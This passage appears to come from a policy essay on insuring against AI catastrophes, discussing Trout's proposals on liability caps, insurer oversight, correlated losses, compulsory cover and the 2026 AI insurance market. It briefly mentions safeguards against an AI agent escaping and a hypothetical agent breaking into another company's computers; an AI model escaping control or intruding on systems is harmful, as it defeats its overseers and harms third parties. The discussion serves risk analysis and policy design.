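Trout accepts that a cap could cause moral hazard but expects little if the cap is high, because he thinks developers would not do much more to prevent a very large disaster than a large one. This may be true of precautions that stop an agent from escaping, but it is doubtful for those that limit the damage afterwards, such as a way to shut down every copy of the agent quickly.

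In earlier work Trout also suggested that the government could insure disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer according to its risk. This is close to the tax on risk that Shavell recommends for firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause. Setting the charge is difficult. Trout says the government's nuclear and terrorism programmes charged essentially flat rates, and he thinks prediction markets might eventually help officials set charges that better reflect risk.

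### How an insurer could make a developer safer

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge a developer less for adopting a safeguard, inspect the developer's systems, or refuse coverage until the developer fixes a problem. It can also leave part of the loss with the developer through a deductible or an exclusion.

These methods have worked elsewhere. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30 percent safer still. From the mid-1980s, American insurers pooled their confidential records of anaesthesia malpractice claims so that doctors could learn from them, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who followed the resulting advice. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one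 in 100,000 in the 1990s, according to Trout and colleagues, though better monitoring equipment probably explains part of this.

Insurance also covers some of the developer's losses, so it improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, argues that insurers can improve on a firm's own decisions only where something already distorts them. He therefore expects insurance to do little about harm to customers, who can switch to a safer product, or about small, frequent accidents, which firms learn about quickly. He expects the most benefit from insurance against rare disasters that hurt third parties.

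Trout estimates that insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay without insurance. His argument about the largest developers therefore relies on other distortions, which he thinks matter more than inability to pay. Developers race for market share, and founders of young technology companies tend to be optimistic. Competitors can copy much of a developer's safety research for free, and one company's disaster could turn the public against all developers. A single insurer covering every leading developer would gain from research that prevented accidents at any of them, and would have no stake in which one won the race.

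Courts often judge negligence by industry custom, so under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping customary safety standards low. It would bring careless developers up to the usual standard but might resist raising that standard. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm developers caused regardless of the standard, so it would have more reason to pay for better safeguards.

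### Losses that are rare, correlated or too large

Experience rating works only if accidents are frequent enough to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If a careful developer has a disaster once in 200 years and a careless one once in 100, both will probably have clean records after a decade. The insurer must then judge their safeguards directly, which is difficult when the technology changes faster than policies are renewed. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, while most policies last a year.

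Cyber insurers have often based premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. Such premiums can discourage a developer from releasing a model too widely, but they don't reward the developer for making the model safer.

Correlated losses cause a different problem. An insurer might cover 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model and its errors hit them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs access to $1 billion at any moment and must charge for that. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so the second case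 is a real possibility.

Some losses are too large for private insurers to cover. American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital for all the risks they cover. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that.

Insurers also miss dangers nobody has thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. An AI disaster could lead them to do the same with AI risks, just when businesses most wanted cover.

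### Trout's compulsory insurance

Trout therefore wants a law requiring a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He opposes a broader requirement with limits of around $100 million, because he expects insurers would compete for that business, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

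Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million, so his proposed law would push developers to form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government would make insurers create a joint pool and charge developers more.

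A mutual would help with the lack of expertise, since its members employ most of the people who understand the systems. But the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because in 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that lost little by sharing safety information, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. The nuclear institute could also report an uncooperative member to a regulator that could close its plant, and AI has no such regulator. A mutual might still be worth having, mainly for its inspections, since two billion dollars of cover would pay for very little of a disaster costing hundreds of billions.

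### Lawyers before safety engineers

An insurer can reduce claims by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers and their customers would sometimes rather pay for lawyers than for safety engineers. An investigation's findings could become evidence of negligence, so companies hide them, and other companies can't learn from the accident.

The evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks, not from AI. After an attack, a lawyer often hires the technical investigators so that legal privilege keeps their findings confidential, and may tell them not to write a full report. Trout also cites research finding that companies insuring against employment claims mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to improve workplaces.

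The same could easily happen with AI. An agent's logs may be the only record of why it broke into another company's computers, and the developer usually holds them. Strict liability would reduce this problem but not remove it. Trout and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose severe incidents and letting them report others anonymously, as pilots do. An insurer could also refuse to pay a large claim until it received a proper technical report.

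### The market in 2026

Most insurance against AI losses is still unintended. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Like a flat levy, these policies don't charge customers less for using AI more safely. They also leave insurers and customers unsure who would pay for a loss, although courts usually read unclear policies in the customer's favour.

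Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording, now that businesses use AI for tasks from marketing to screening job applicants.

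Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, worries that insurers' retreat from AI will slow its adoption (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). It may, but excluding AI losses from a policy also makes a solvent business bear them itself, which gives it more reason to be careful than it had when insurers covered those losses without charging for the risk.

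Several companies sell policies that explicitly cover AI. They include Munich Re, Chubb (through a programme for Google Cloud customers) and start-ups such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which advertised limits of up to $50 million in 2025. Trout says these policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents. Most businesses have not yet bought one, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

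The largest developers already bear much of their own risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower, and that the company had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. In its October 2026 IPO filing, Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. It also disclosed that it had promised to cover some of other parties' losses without limit, and that insurance had not covered the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

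Alphabet and Microsoft own *captives*, insurance companies that cover only their parent. Insuring through a captive moves money within the group, so the parent still gains by preventing accidents it would have to pay for. But no outside insurer inspects the parent's models or can refuse to cover them, so Trout would not let captives satisfy his insurance requirement.
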